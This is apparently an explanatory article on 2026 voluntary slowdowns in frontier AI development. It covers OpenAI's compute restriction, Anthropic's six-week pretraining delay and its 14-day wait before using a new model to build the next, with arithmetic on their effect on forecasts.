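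Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the analysis, and that total use fell by only about 2%. A forecaster who assumed that restricting Astra would leave its chips idle would have greatly overestimated the effect on research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that this happened inside a company that wanted the restriction to work. However, the figures cover only one week and measure compute rather than progress. Researchers may learn less from an experiment on an older model than from the Astra experiment it replaced.

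Anthropic's slowdown was still in force in early December. In an essay published on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and related work to safety projects. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time.

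A six-week pause is small relative to a forecast measured in years, and a delay at one company barely changes when *somebody* will build AGI. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A long pause would therefore have to include several companies, and eventually more than one country, to move the date much. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He thinks progress will increasingly be limited by the level of confidence in monitoring.

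Anthropic's other new rule, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one, could matter more to the feedback loop. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If each round of improvement takes three months, a 14-day wait reduces the number of rounds in a year by at most 13%, and a 90-day wait by about half. Anthropic can keep using older models during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller. But if automation shortened each round to a month, the same 14 days could remove almost a third of the rounds. A fixed wait therefore has the most effect in the scenario the earliest forecasts describe, where each model quickly helps build the next.
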